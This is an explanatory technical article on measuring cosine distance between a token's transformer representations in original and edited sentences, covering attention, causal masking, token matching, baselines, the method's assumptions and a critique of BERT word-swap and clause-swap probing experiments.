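# Cosine distance between token representations as a measure of which tokens carry sentence-specific information

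## What is a token representation, and what does cosine distance measure?

A transformer language model is a neural network that splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and represents each one with a list of numbers, called a vector. The model updates each vector in a series of steps, so that it comes to depend on the sentence around the token. Cosine distance measures how much two vectors differ in direction. To find out where in a sentence a model holds information about that sentence, researchers alter the sentence, run the model again, and look for the tokens whose vectors have changed direction the most. How much this tells them depends on how the model builds the vectors and on which differences between vectors show up in the angle between them.

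### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A token is often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Each model has a fixed vocabulary and splits any word outside it into smaller pieces (subwords) that are in it. For example, BERT, a language model from Google, has a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). It also adds a special marker at the front of every input, for use in classification, and a second marker to separate sentences. These markers have vectors like any other token, so a figure for "all tokens in the sentence" may or may not include them.

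A token representation is the vector a model produces for one token at one layer. Papers also use the terms "hidden state" and "contextual embedding". In BERT, a token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two sentences it belongs to. Researchers often call this sum layer 0, and it contains nothing about the neighbouring words. The smaller version of BERT then has twelve layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. A ten-token sentence therefore has 130 vectors, counting layer 0, and each vector has 768 numbers.

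The layers follow the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and each has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. The layer adds each part's output to the vector that part received, and this addition is called the residual connection.

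In the original design, a normalisation step rescales the vector after each addition. Current decoder models (explained below) often normalise the input to each step instead. For example, *Weight Patching* (2026) gives the attention step as Z′ = Z + Attn(Norm(Z)), where Z holds the vectors of all the tokens. In both designs, the vector is a running sum of its starting point and whatever the layers have added since, which researchers call the residual stream.

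### How attention brings in the rest of the sentence

From each token's vector, attention computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j. (A dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results.) It divides these scores by the square root of d, the number of coordinates in a key, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is a weighted sum of the value vectors:

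output(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j) · value(j), with w(i, j) = softmaxⱼ( query(i) · key(j) / √d )

In "The lawyer questioned the judge", the attention weights for "questioned" might be 0.6 on "lawyer" and 0.1 on each of the other four words, including "questioned" itself. The value vector of "lawyer" then has six times the weight of any other in the sum. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel (twelve in the smaller BERT), each with its own learned weights, and combines their outputs before adding them to the token's vector.

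Attention is the only part of the network that passes information between tokens. If changing "lawyer" to "lawyers" changes the vector of "questioned" at some layer, attention must have passed that information to "questioned" in that layer or an earlier one.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tried to measure the mixing. They ran 408 examples from a paraphrase corpus through BERT and computed how strongly each token representation responds to a small change in each input vector. They then calculated each input token's share of the total response. The median share of a token's own input was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, about 30% of tokens responded more to some other token's input than to their own. These shares measure only sensitivity, and a word with a 10.7% share can still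 be easy to identify from its vector.

### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder, so each token can attend to words on its left and right. Devlin and colleagues trained it by choosing 15% of the tokens, replacing most of them with a mask token, and having the model predict the originals from the surrounding context.

GPT and more recent model families such as Qwen3, Gemma and Mistral are decoders. Developers train a decoder to predict the next token, which would be trivial if each token could attend to later ones. A causal mask prevents this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later token, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) writes the mask as a matrix. In the resulting matrix of attention weights, which has one row per token, every entry above the diagonal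 is zero.

In a decoder, editing a sentence cannot change the vectors of tokens before the edit, because a token's vector doesn't depend on anything to its right. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, compare "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". In a decoder, the vectors for "She", "loves" and "summer" are identical in both sentences at every layer, while in BERT all three could change. Finding no change at a token before the edit is therefore informative only in an encoder, since a decoder's architecture guarantees it.

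One way around the causal mask is to feed in the sentence twice and take the vectors from the second copy, where every token can attend to the whole first copy. Springer and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B with sentences that shared a first half, averaging the second-copy vectors for that half only. These averages typically had higher cosine similarity when the second halves were paraphrases than when they differed in meaning, so the vectors for the first half contained information about the second. Kukić and colleagues fine-tuned seven decoders on repeated input, and all seven beat the encoders RoBERTa and ModernBERT on average across four tasks that require a label for each token.

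### What counts as sentence-specific information

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, illustrates dependence on context with the word "dog" in two sentences, one beginning "A panda dog is running" and the other "A dog is trying". If a model gave "dog" the same vector in both, that vector would not reflect the context. But "dog" is the third word in one sentence and the second in the other, so some of the difference between its vectors could come from position alone.

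A cleaner pair is "The lawyer questioned the judge" and "The lawyers questioned the judge". The word "questioned" is in the same position in both, and its past-tense form is the same for one lawyer or several. If we can still tell from its vector whether there was one lawyer or several, the vector carries sentence-specific information, which is information about the sentence beyond what the token's own identity and position reveal.

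Researchers usually test whether a token's representation carries information about other words in the sentence with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from token representations and then tested on new sentences. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) trained probes on one word position at a time in five-word sentences, using 4,000 sentences for training and 1,000 for testing. Their probes predicted the gender of the subject noun from BERT's other tokens with about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On GPT's tokens to the left of the noun, they did no better than chance, because the causal mask prevents tokens from receiving information from later words.

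A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) define it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the researcher overwrites some of a model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, and observes the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of copying one vector from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that vector was enough to cause the shift.

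### The angle between two vectors

Cosine distance needs neither a trained classifier nor an intervention inside the model. Call a token's representation in one sentence a, and its representation in the other sentence b. Their cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, and the cosine distance is one minus that:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|) = cos θ

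cosine distance = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the vectors. The distance is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

For example, let a = (2, 1, 2) and b = (2, 2, 1). Both have length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Their dot product is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8, so the cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.889. The cosine distance is 1/9, about 0.111, and the angle is about 27 degrees.

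Some papers report the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance instead. For vectors of length one, the two measures convert exactly. Expanding the square gives

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos θ = 2 × cosine distance

This holds in the example. Dividing both vectors by 3 makes their difference (0, −1/3, 1/3), whose squared length is 2/9, twice the cosine distance of 1/9.

| Angle | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance (unit vectors) |
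|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.174 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.518 |
| 60° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1.414 |
| 180° | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Cosine distance is not proportional to angle. For small angles, it grows with the square of the angle (it is close to θ²/2, with θ in radians), so a turn of 30 degrees has almost nine times the cosine distance of a turn of 10. Cosine distances also do not add up along a path. Two successive turns of 30 degrees in the same direction have distances of 0.134 each, or 0.268 together, while the full 60-degree turn has a distance of 0.5. Ranking tokens by cosine distance or by angle gives the same order, but ratios and averages depend on which measure is used. A token that changed "nine times as much" as another by cosine distance may have turned through an angle only three times as wide.

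Cosine distance does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. Doubling b to (4, 4, 2) doubles both its dot product with a, to 16, and its length, to 6, so the cosine is still 16/18 = 8/9. The cosine distance between b and the doubled vector is zero, although the straight-line distance between them is 3. If an edit to the sentence made a token's vector longer without changing its direction, the cosine distance between the old and new vectors would also be zero.

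Length still matters indirectly because of the running sum. Adding the same vector turns a long vector much less than a short one. In the example, b equals a plus (0, 1, −1), which can be thought of as what attention added. If the starting vector were ten times longer, (20, 10, 20), the same addition would give (20, 11, 19), and the cosine distance between the two would be about 0.001 instead of 0.111.

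Brunner and colleagues have some evidence that the angle between vectors is the right thing to measure, at least in BERT. They trained a linear map from token representations back to input vectors, then picked the nearest input token in the same sentence. Using cosine distance, they identified the right token 93% of the time at the last layer, and cosine distance worked better than Euclidean distance. They conjecture that BERT encodes most of a token's identity in the angle. But their result concerns token identity, which is by definition different from sentence-specific information. Choosing among the few dozen tokens of one sentence is also far easier than choosing among the roughly 30,000 in BERT's vocabulary.

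A cosine distance is also hard to interpret without knowing the typical distance between unrelated tokens. Token representations cluster in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated tokens can be only a small distance apart. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, by contrast, are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine distance near 1.

The angle between two vectors may be a poor guide to how much the information in them differs. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compares different ways of representing the same sentence in four models related to BERT. In one of these models, Electra, the average of the token vectors was almost perpendicular to the vector of the classification marker. Yet probes performed about equally well with either vector on a benchmark of 216 language tasks, and a system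 trained to detect phrase structure from one kind of vector also worked on the other. In RoBERTa, vectors that were close together by cosine had very different scores.

Nastase and Merlo attribute their result to linguistic information being encoded in weighted combinations of coordinates, which cosine similarity does not capture. They did not compare one token across two sentences, so their result does not directly refute using cosine distance for that comparison. But it does mean that a token's vector may change direction a lot and still hold much the same information.

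## How is a token compared with itself across two sentences, and what does the comparison assume?

To see how far an edit turns a token's vector, a researcher runs the same model twice, once on the original sentence and once on the edited one. The model's weights stay the same, so apart from small numerical effects, any difference between the runs comes from the edit. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, did this on BERT with two edits. One exchanged two neighbouring words, and the other exchanged two clauses joined by "and" or "but". The general procedure has six steps:

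1. Choose an edit, such as changing "lawyer" to "lawyers", and apply it to many sentences.
2. Run the model on both versions of each sentence and save every token's vector at every layer.
3. Match each token in the original to its counterpart in the edited version.
4. Compute the cosine distance between the two vectors of each matched pair, at every layer.
5. Average the distances within classes of token (for example, words that the edit moved and words that it left in place) over all the sentences.
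6. Compare these averages with a baseline, which is the distance to expect without the effect under study.

Let h(i, l) be the vector of token i at layer l in the original sentence, and h′(j, l) the vector of token j at the same layer in the edited one. Let m(i) be the position in the edited sentence of the token that matches token i. The per-token change is then

Δ(i, l) = 1 − cos( h(i, l), h′(m(i), l) )

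If the edit replaces one token with another and moves nothing, m(i) is simply i. Otherwise, someone has to work out the matching.

### Matching the tokens

Mohebbi and colleagues give the example "the glass broke and i cut myself", which becomes "i cut myself and the glass broke" when the clauses change places. The matching is:

| Token | the | glass | broke | and | i | cut | myself | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
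| Original position, i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Edited position, m(i) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Comparing position 1 with position 1 would pair "the" with "i", and the distance would mostly reflect the difference between two words. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, write the matching as a matrix. They stack a sentence's T word vectors, each with d coordinates, into a matrix Z. If the matrix P describes the reordering and Z̃ holds the vectors from the reordered sentence, their measure is

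distortion = ‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td)

Multiplying by P⁻¹ puts the rows back in their original order before the subtraction. The result is a straight-line distance for the whole sentence instead of a cosine distance for each token, but Alleman and colleagues report similar results with other measures, including average cosine distance.

Matching doesn't remove the effect of moving a word. BERT adds a position vector to each token at layer 0, so "the" has a non-zero change there, before attention has passed any information between tokens. "And" doesn't change at that layer, because both clauses have three words and it stays in fourth place. The change in a moved word therefore includes a change of position, which is not sentence-specific information.

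A word that the model splits into subwords has several vectors. Mohebbi and colleagues keep the pieces separate, so exchanging two words can involve more than two tokens. Alleman and colleagues average the vectors of a word's pieces and compare the averages. *Perturbed Masking* (2020), which measures how far a masked token's vector moves when the researcher masks a second token as well, averages the effects on the pieces. Averaging the vectors can give a different result from averaging the effects. Suppose a word has two pieces with identical vectors, and an edit turns one of them 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right. The average vector gets shorter but keeps its direction, so the cosine distance between the averages before and after the edit is zero, while the average of the two pieces' distances is 0.134.

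An inserted word has no counterpart in the original sentence, so it is left out of the comparison, and every later token in the original is matched with the token one position further along in the edited sentence. Typos can cause the same shift less visibly, because a misspelt word may split into more tokens than the correct one. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared GPT-2's vectors for clean and corrupted text after cutting both to 128 tokens. They point out that this made the two sets of vectors the same size but did not align the tokens. Their similarity scores for typos therefore reflect both real changes in the vectors and mismatched tokens.

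The safest choice is an edit that keeps the number of tokens the same. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured the effect of typos in three recent models, using only typos that did not change the word's token count. When lengths have to differ, researchers can match spans of text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) labels spans by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. It uses the labels to find which connections inside a model matter for a task, but they could also be used to pair spans for a cosine comparison, after averaging the vectors within each span.

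Tokens that the edit replaces need a separate class. "Lawyer" and "lawyers" have different vectors at layer 0 whatever the rest of the sentence is. In experiments by David and colleagues, a typo rotated the misspelt token's vector by 43 to 56 degrees on average. Including such tokens in an average would obscure the much smaller changes elsewhere.

### Why earlier tokens cannot change in a decoder

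In a decoder, tokens before the edit have zero change because of the causal mask. Their vectors are identical in the two runs at layer 0, and each later layer computes them only from one another, so they stay identical at every layer.

These zeros can distort an average. If we change "lawyer" to "lawyers" in "The lawyer questioned the judge", a decoder's vectors can change at "questioned", "the" and "judge". If we change "judge" to "judges" instead, the vectors for the four words before it cannot change, so the average change over the unedited words would be zero, however well the model represents whether a noun is singular or plural. Averages for decoders should include only tokens after the edit.

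The guarantee fails without a causal mask, as *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) shows with a two-token counterexample. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) gives a real example from a model that uses the same classification marker as BERT. The paper compares "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" with "Enjoying a beautiful walk at the beach!". Both sentences start with the same three words, but the Euclidean distances between those words' vectors at layer 8 are 4.2, 6.6 and 7.1.

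A decoder's zero distances may not be exact on real hardware, because computers round each sum and the order in which a processor adds numbers can depend on how many texts it handles at once. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and ran each on the same text under different conditions. Repeating a run with identical settings reproduced the scores exactly. But at reduced (16-bit) precision, changing only the batch shape moved up to 56.7 percentage points of predicted probability from some labels to others.

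Padding, the filler that brings a batch of texts to the same length, caused a different error. Kasa and colleagues' GPT-2 classifiers had padding on the left and counted it when numbering positions, so changing the amount of padding changed every real token's position. This changed the predicted label in about one in five comparisons. They measured output scores, not token vectors, but a model computes its scores from the vectors, so padding needs the same care when comparing vectors. In a decoder, any sizeable distance for a token before the edit points to an error in the set-up.

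### Choosing a baseline

The easiest baseline is the change in the other tokens of the same sentence, which Mohebbi and colleagues used for "and" and "but" after exchanging clauses. The studied token's change and the baseline come from the same pair of runs and the same layer, so a layer that is generally sensitive to edits raises both. But the tokens may differ in ways unrelated to the studied effect. In the sentence about the broken glass, the exchange gives "and" a new neighbour on each side, while "glass" and "cut" keep the same neighbours, so a larger change at "and" might reflect only its new neighbours. This baseline also fails if the edit strongly affects the whole sentence, because no token will then stand out.

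Another option is to compare the same token in two unrelated sentences, which shows how far its vector turns when the entire context changes. David and colleagues did this with the marker that ends a user's message, at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that its vectors were 34.6 degrees apart on average between unrelated prompts. The table compares this with the effect of three small edits and converts the angles into approximate cosine distances.

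| Edit | Tokens before the marker | Angle | Share of baseline angle | Cosine distance | Share of baseline distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo using a neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° | 14% | 0.003 | 2% |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 23% | 0.009 | 5% |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 76% | 0.104 | 59% |
| Unrelated prompt | – | 34.6° | 100% | 0.177 | 100% |

The same typo's effect is 14% of the baseline effect in degrees but only 2% in cosine distance, so such a percentage means little unless the researcher names the measure.

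Alleman and colleagues calculate a similar baseline instead of measuring one. They first standardise each coordinate of the vectors to mean zero and variance one over a large set of sentences. If an edit replaced all of a sentence's vectors with unrelated random ones, the squared difference in each coordinate would average 2, and their distortion measure would be close to √2, the straight-line distance between two unit vectors at right angles. For unstandardised vectors, a right angle can be far too high a baseline, as in Llama, where the baseline is 34.6 degrees.

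To find out which aspect of an edit changed a token's representation, researchers need a control edit that disturbs the sentence about as much but leaves the studied property intact. Comparisons with the other tokens or with unrelated sentences can't show this. Alleman and colleagues tested whether BERT represents phrases by swapping two whole phrases in some sentences and two non-phrase stretches of the same lengths in others. Both edits move the same number of words, so a difference between their effects points to phrase structure.

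They also swapped neighbouring words, either within a phrase or across a phrase boundary. This control was less clean because words in the same phrase also tend to occur together more often. To check whether this explained the difference between the two kinds of swap, they divided the pairs by how strongly the words were associated, and the difference remained in both groups. In untrained models, the distortion was constant across layers and types of edit, so the pattern in BERT must come from training and not from the architecture alone.

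Chan and colleagues used a control edit for a different purpose. They replaced tokens with ones chosen to damage GPT-2's predictions and compared the results with those of putting random tokens in the same positions. In the sentence about the lawyer, a researcher studying grammatical number could compare the effect of changing "lawyer" to "lawyers" with the effect of changing it to "banker".

### What a non-zero distance proves

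Suppose the vector for "questioned" turns by 5 degrees when "lawyer" becomes "lawyers", and numerical error is much smaller than this. Then the vector depends on the edit, and someone who had both vectors could tell which of the two sentences an unlabeled copy of either one came from.

But this person would be comparing the vector with two stored examples. The result doesn't show that a general rule could separate singular from plural in other sentences, or that the model uses the difference. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes methods that inspect representations without training a classifier as "fundamentally correlational". This is fair with respect to the model's output, but the edit is still a proper experiment on the vector, since it's the only difference between the two runs.

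A token with a cosine distance of zero may also carry sentence-specific information. Its vector may have changed in length, which cosine distance doesn't measure, or it may hold information about a property that this edit didn't change.

### Five assumptions

To treat the tokens with the largest distances as the ones that carry the most information, researchers must assume that the tokens are matched correctly, that the edit changes only the studied property, and that a larger rotation means more information. They must also assume that the information is in a vector's direction, not its length, and that it sits at single positions.

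Even when every word has an obvious counterpart, there can be more than one legitimate way to match tokens. If we turn "The lawyer questioned the judge" into "The judge questioned the lawyer", we can match "lawyer" with "lawyer", and the distance will reflect its change from subject to object. If we instead match subject with subject, we compare "lawyer" with "judge", and the distance will reflect the change of word. The two occurrences of "the" raise the same problem, because we can match each one by its noun or by its place in the sentence.

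Edits also tend to change more than one property. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) edited the gender and number of nouns in Spanish sentences. Making "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) feminine changes all three words, giving "la programadora talentosa". The researchers wrote an algorithm that uses a sentence's grammatical structure to change the dependent words to agree with the noun. A native speaker checked 100 edited sentences and found 73 correct.

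Even a correct edit can change how plausible a sentence is. The algorithm turns "the woman gave birth to 6 babies" into "the man gave birth to 6 babies", and the change in each vector may reflect the strangeness of the event as well as the noun's gender. Writing sentences from a fixed template gives more control, but the results may not generalise. Amini and colleagues found that the average effect of an edit on BERT's vectors pointed in quite different directions for template sentences and natural ones.

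The most doubtful of the five assumptions is that a larger rotation means more information. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It output both perfectly on new inputs. But in the last layer before the output, a linear regression on the easy feature's value explained over 50% of the variance in the network's vectors, while a regression on the hard feature's value explained only about 5%. The experiment and this way of measuring variance come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024).

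If a feature shifts every vector by the same amount, the variance it explains is proportional to the square of the shift, and so is the cosine distance when the angle is small. We therefore estimate that editing the easy feature would produce about ten times the cosine distance of editing the hard one, although the network outputs both equally well. This was a simple network, not a language model, but Lampinen and colleagues say that similar biases occur in transformers.

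The assumption about length is easier to check. David and colleagues found that typos left the lengths of the vectors roughly unchanged, so cosine distance lost little information by ignoring length in their experiments. Other edits might change the lengths more, which a researcher can check by reporting the ratio of the two lengths next to each distance.

David and colleagues report angles in degrees partly because the angle of a rotation is roughly proportional to the most that the rotation can change a linear probe's score, while cosine distance is not. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates. When a vector of length R turns through an angle θ without changing length, its tip moves by 2R sin(θ/2), and the probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of the probe's weight vector. The actual change can be smaller, and it is zero if the vector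 moves at right angles to the probe's weights.

Finally, the information may be spread across several positions. Alleman and colleagues note that attention can distribute information about one word among many of the sentence's vectors, so they measure the whole sentence at once. If ten tokens, all with vectors of length one, turn by 5 degrees each, every one of them has a cosine distance of 0.004 and none stands out. But together they have moved as far in a straight line as one token that turns by 16 degrees.

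Two tokens can together hold information that neither holds alone. Suppose one token's vector points left or right at random from sentence to sentence, and a second token's vector points the same way as the first if there is one lawyer and the opposite way if there are several. We would need both vectors to tell whether there is one lawyer or several. If changing "lawyer" to "lawyers" reversed the second vector, its cosine distance would be large, but a probe trained on that token alone would still do no better than guessing.

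### A counterexample

Ranking tokens by distance can therefore put them in the wrong order. To see how wrong, suppose that we change the subject from singular to plural in many sentences, and follow two tokens, A and B. Their vectors have length one and lie close to a common direction u. Token A turns by 30 degrees, along a direction r that varies at random between sentences:

A, singular: cos 15° · u + sin 15° · r

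A, plural: cos 15° · u − sin 15° · r

Token B turns by only 5 degrees, but always along the same direction v:

B, singular: cos 2.5° · u + sin 2.5° · v

B, plural: cos 2.5° · u − sin 2.5° · v

Here r and v are unit vectors perpendicular to u. The cosine distance is 1 − cos 30° = 0.134 for token A and 1 − cos 5° = 0.004 for token B. By this measure, A changes 35 times as much as B.

For token A, no probe, however complex, can tell singular from plural on a new sentence better than by guessing. The directions r and −r are equally likely, so over many sentences the singular and plural vectors have exactly the same distribution. For token B, a probe can always tell them apart using the dot product with v, which is 0.044 for every singular sentence and −0.044 for every plural one.

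A probe can still read token B after we add a good deal of noise. Suppose we add a random vector of length 0.26, as large as the random part of A, to B's vector, and use a different one for each sentence. In a model with 768 dimensions, the noise along v has a standard deviation of about 0.26/√768, or 0.009. The signal of 0.044 is more than four times that, so a probe that had learned v would be wrong in fewer than one sentence in 100,000.

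In a real model, the direction of a change would not be truly random. It might depend on the verb, for example, in which case a probe that took the verb into account could recover the number from token A. But that rule would be harder to learn than the one for token B, and the cosine distance would not show the difference in difficulty.

One remedy is to average the changes as vectors before measuring their size. In their study of Spanish, Amini and colleagues subtract the vector for one version of a sentence from the vector for the other, then average the differences over all the sentences. For token A, each difference has a length of 0.52, but over 1,000 sentences the differences mostly cancel, and their average has a length of about 0.016. For token B, the average still has a length of 0.087, so B now has the larger measured change.

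Amini and colleagues also measured how consistent the changes are, and their results fall between A and B. When they edited the gender or number of nouns, a single direction explained close to 20% of the resulting variance in the nouns' vectors in BERT and RoBERTa. In a Spanish version of GPT-2, one or two directions explained more than half. These figures are only for the edited nouns, whose form changes with the edit. The changes in neighbouring words' vectors could be more or less consistent.

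## What did the word-swap and clause-swap experiments on BERT find?

Mohebbi and colleagues found that when two neighbouring words in a sentence are swapped, BERT's vectors for those two words change direction the most. When two clauses are swapped, the vector for the "and" or "but" between them changes direction, while the other words' vectors hardly change. They concluded that BERT encodes the oddity of the new order in those tokens. We think the measurements are useful but do not establish this, because the tokens whose vectors changed direction most are also the ones whose neighbours changed most.

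### How a probe pointed to particular tokens

Mohebbi and colleagues used the smaller, 12-layer BERT, in the version that converts all text to lower case. They saw very similar patterns with RoBERTa but reported only the BERT results.

Their sentences came from SentEval, a benchmark that includes ten probing tasks. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues built these tasks in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* (2018), using sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing. In the word-swap task, half the sentences have two adjacent words swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?", and a classifier has to identify those sentences. In the clause-swap task, every sentence has two coordinate clauses, and half the sentences have them in reverse order. For example, one original sentence opens with "They might be only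 memories", followed by "but" and a clause about still being able to feel each of them, and the inverted version starts with the clause about feeling them.

For each layer, Mohebbi and colleagues trained a classifier on the average of a sentence's token vectors, leaving out the classification marker at the front. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

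| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swap | 57 | 72 | 84 | 87 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 89 |
| Clause swap | 55 | 57 | 60 | 62 | 66 | 71 | 74 | 75 | 76 | 74 | 73 | 72 |

These figures describe whole sentences. To find out which tokens the classifier relied on, Mohebbi and colleagues computed a saliency score for each one. Let y be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, and let g(l) be the gradient of y with respect to the average vector at layer l. The gradient has one number per coordinate, which is the rate at which y would rise if that coordinate of the average rose. The score is its dot product with the token's own vector:

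saliency(i, l) = g(l) · h(i, l)

A token scores high if its vector has large values in the coordinates the classifier is sensitive to. The mean of the tokens' scores equals the dot product of g(l) with the average token vector, so each score reflects how much its token contributes to that dot product.

On other SentEval tasks, the high-scoring tokens made linguistic sense. When the classifier estimated the length of a sentence, the full stop and the closing separator contributed most in the higher layers. When it identified the tense of the main verb, the word endings "s" and "ed", which are separate tokens in BERT's vocabulary, scored high. On the clause-swap task, "and" and "but" had some of the highest scores, and these rose through the layers. These results suggested looking at individual tokens.

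### Swapping two words

SentEval doesn't mark which words are in the wrong order, so Mohebbi and colleagues made their own pairs of original and altered sentences. They swapped two adjacent words at random in the intact test sentences, avoiding punctuation and the beginning of the sentence. For each altered sentence, they computed the rank correlation between the saliency scores and a list with a 1 for each swapped token and a 0 for every other token. This correlation rose strongly over the first few layers, but the same positions in the original sentences showed no such trend.

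They then compared each token's vectors in the two versions. The swapped tokens had larger cosine distances than the others, and their average distance closely followed the classifier's accuracy across the layers. They plotted the distances without giving numbers, so it's hard to say how many times more the swapped tokens changed. They also used plain cosine distance, which a few dominant dimensions can largely determine in BERT.

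Mohebbi and colleagues take the match between distance and accuracy as support for their hypothesis that BERT encodes abnormalities in the swapped tokens. We give this match less weight because accuracy climbs from 57% to 84% between layers 1 and 3 and is almost flat after layer 6, so any quantity that rises early and then levels off would match it. A word's distance from its original vector could easily do this even if BERT did not encode that the order was wrong. Attention brings in context at every layer, so the vector of a word with new neighbours would gradually move away from the original.

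A moved word's vector can also change because the word's grammatical role changes. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) found that probes for grammatical role were highly accurate in BERT's higher layers, both on normal sentences and on versions with the subject and object swapped. A noun's vector therefore depends on whether the noun is the subject or the object in that particular sentence. This information is sentence-specific, but it is not about how odd the word is in that sentence. The study also scrambled sentences locally, so that no word moved more than two places, and found that a word's approximate position did not explain the result.

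### Where attention changed

To find the source of the distances, Mohebbi and colleagues looked at what each token receives from every other token through attention. They used a measure from Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), which they call the attention-norm. Token i receives a vector from token j through each of the layer's 12 attention heads, and the attention-norm is the length of the sum of these vectors:

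β(i, j) = | Σ w(i, j) · f( h(j) ) |, summed over the heads

Here w(i, j) is a head's attention weight, and f turns token j's vector into the vector that head would pass on if the weight were 1. Attention weights alone would be misleading because a token can have a large weight but a very short vector after f is applied.

A ten-token sentence gives a ten-by-ten map of these lengths at each layer. The researchers computed the map for both versions of a sentence, restored the second map's rows and columns to the original order, and took the absolute difference in each cell. They centred each difference map on the swapped pair, averaged the maps over all the examples, and summed them across layers. Most of the change was in and immediately around the swapped pair, and it spread only slightly to other tokens in the higher layers.

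They conclude that changes in attention may explain the distances. Alleman and colleagues tested a similar idea statistically on their own swaps of adjacent words. They had found that a swap changed BERT's vectors more when the two words were further apart in the sentence's grammatical tree. When they controlled for the change in attention weights, this relationship became much weaker but did not disappear, which suggests that changes from earlier layers also contribute.

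The maps show no change if a token receives a vector of the same length but a different direction after the swap, because β is a length. Value Zeroing, a later method, measures the effect on the receiving token's direction instead. We would also expect change to concentrate around the swap because the tokens there have new neighbours, whether or not BERT encodes the oddity.

### Swapping two clauses

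Mohebbi and colleagues kept the 9,883 of the 10,000 clause-swap test sentences that contain "and" or "but". The data includes each sentence in only one order, so they recovered the original of each inverted sentence by swapping its clauses back. Then they computed the cosine distance between each token's vectors in the two versions.

Mohebbi and colleagues found that the conjunction's representation changed substantially, while they saw "nearly no change" in the other words. The conjunction's distance, its saliency score and the classifier's accuracy followed similar curves through the layers. The researchers infer that BERT "somehow encodes oddity" in the conjunction. Their summary of the work, *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, repeats this interpretation.

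The result is striking because the conjunction is the one word that the edit doesn't move to another clause position. But the accuracy that it tracks is a weak indicator of oddity. Conneau and colleagues tried the task on a recurrent network with random, untrained weights and ordinary word vectors as input. A classifier on its output scored 68.3%, compared with 76% for BERT's best layer. A classifier on the plain average of the word vectors, which ignores word order, scored only 54.8%. A classifier can therefore get much of BERT's accuracy from knowing roughly which words come early and which come late. For instance, it could learn that pronouns are more common than names in the second clause.

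BERT also holds information about the clause swap outside the conjunction. In an appendix, Mohebbi and colleagues compare their averaged vectors with the vector of the classification marker, which they had left out of the average. From layer 8 to layer 12, the marker alone gave a clause-swap accuracy 1 to 4 percentage points higher than the averaged vectors did.

The study includes one control experiment, which checked whether the saliency scores reflected patterns the classifiers had learned from their training data more than they reflected BERT. Mohebbi and colleagues retrained the classifiers on 10% of the data and correlated the new scores with the old ones within each sentence. For word swaps, the rank correlation averaged 0.79 over the layers. For clause swaps, it averaged 0.54 and reached 0.85 at the best layer.

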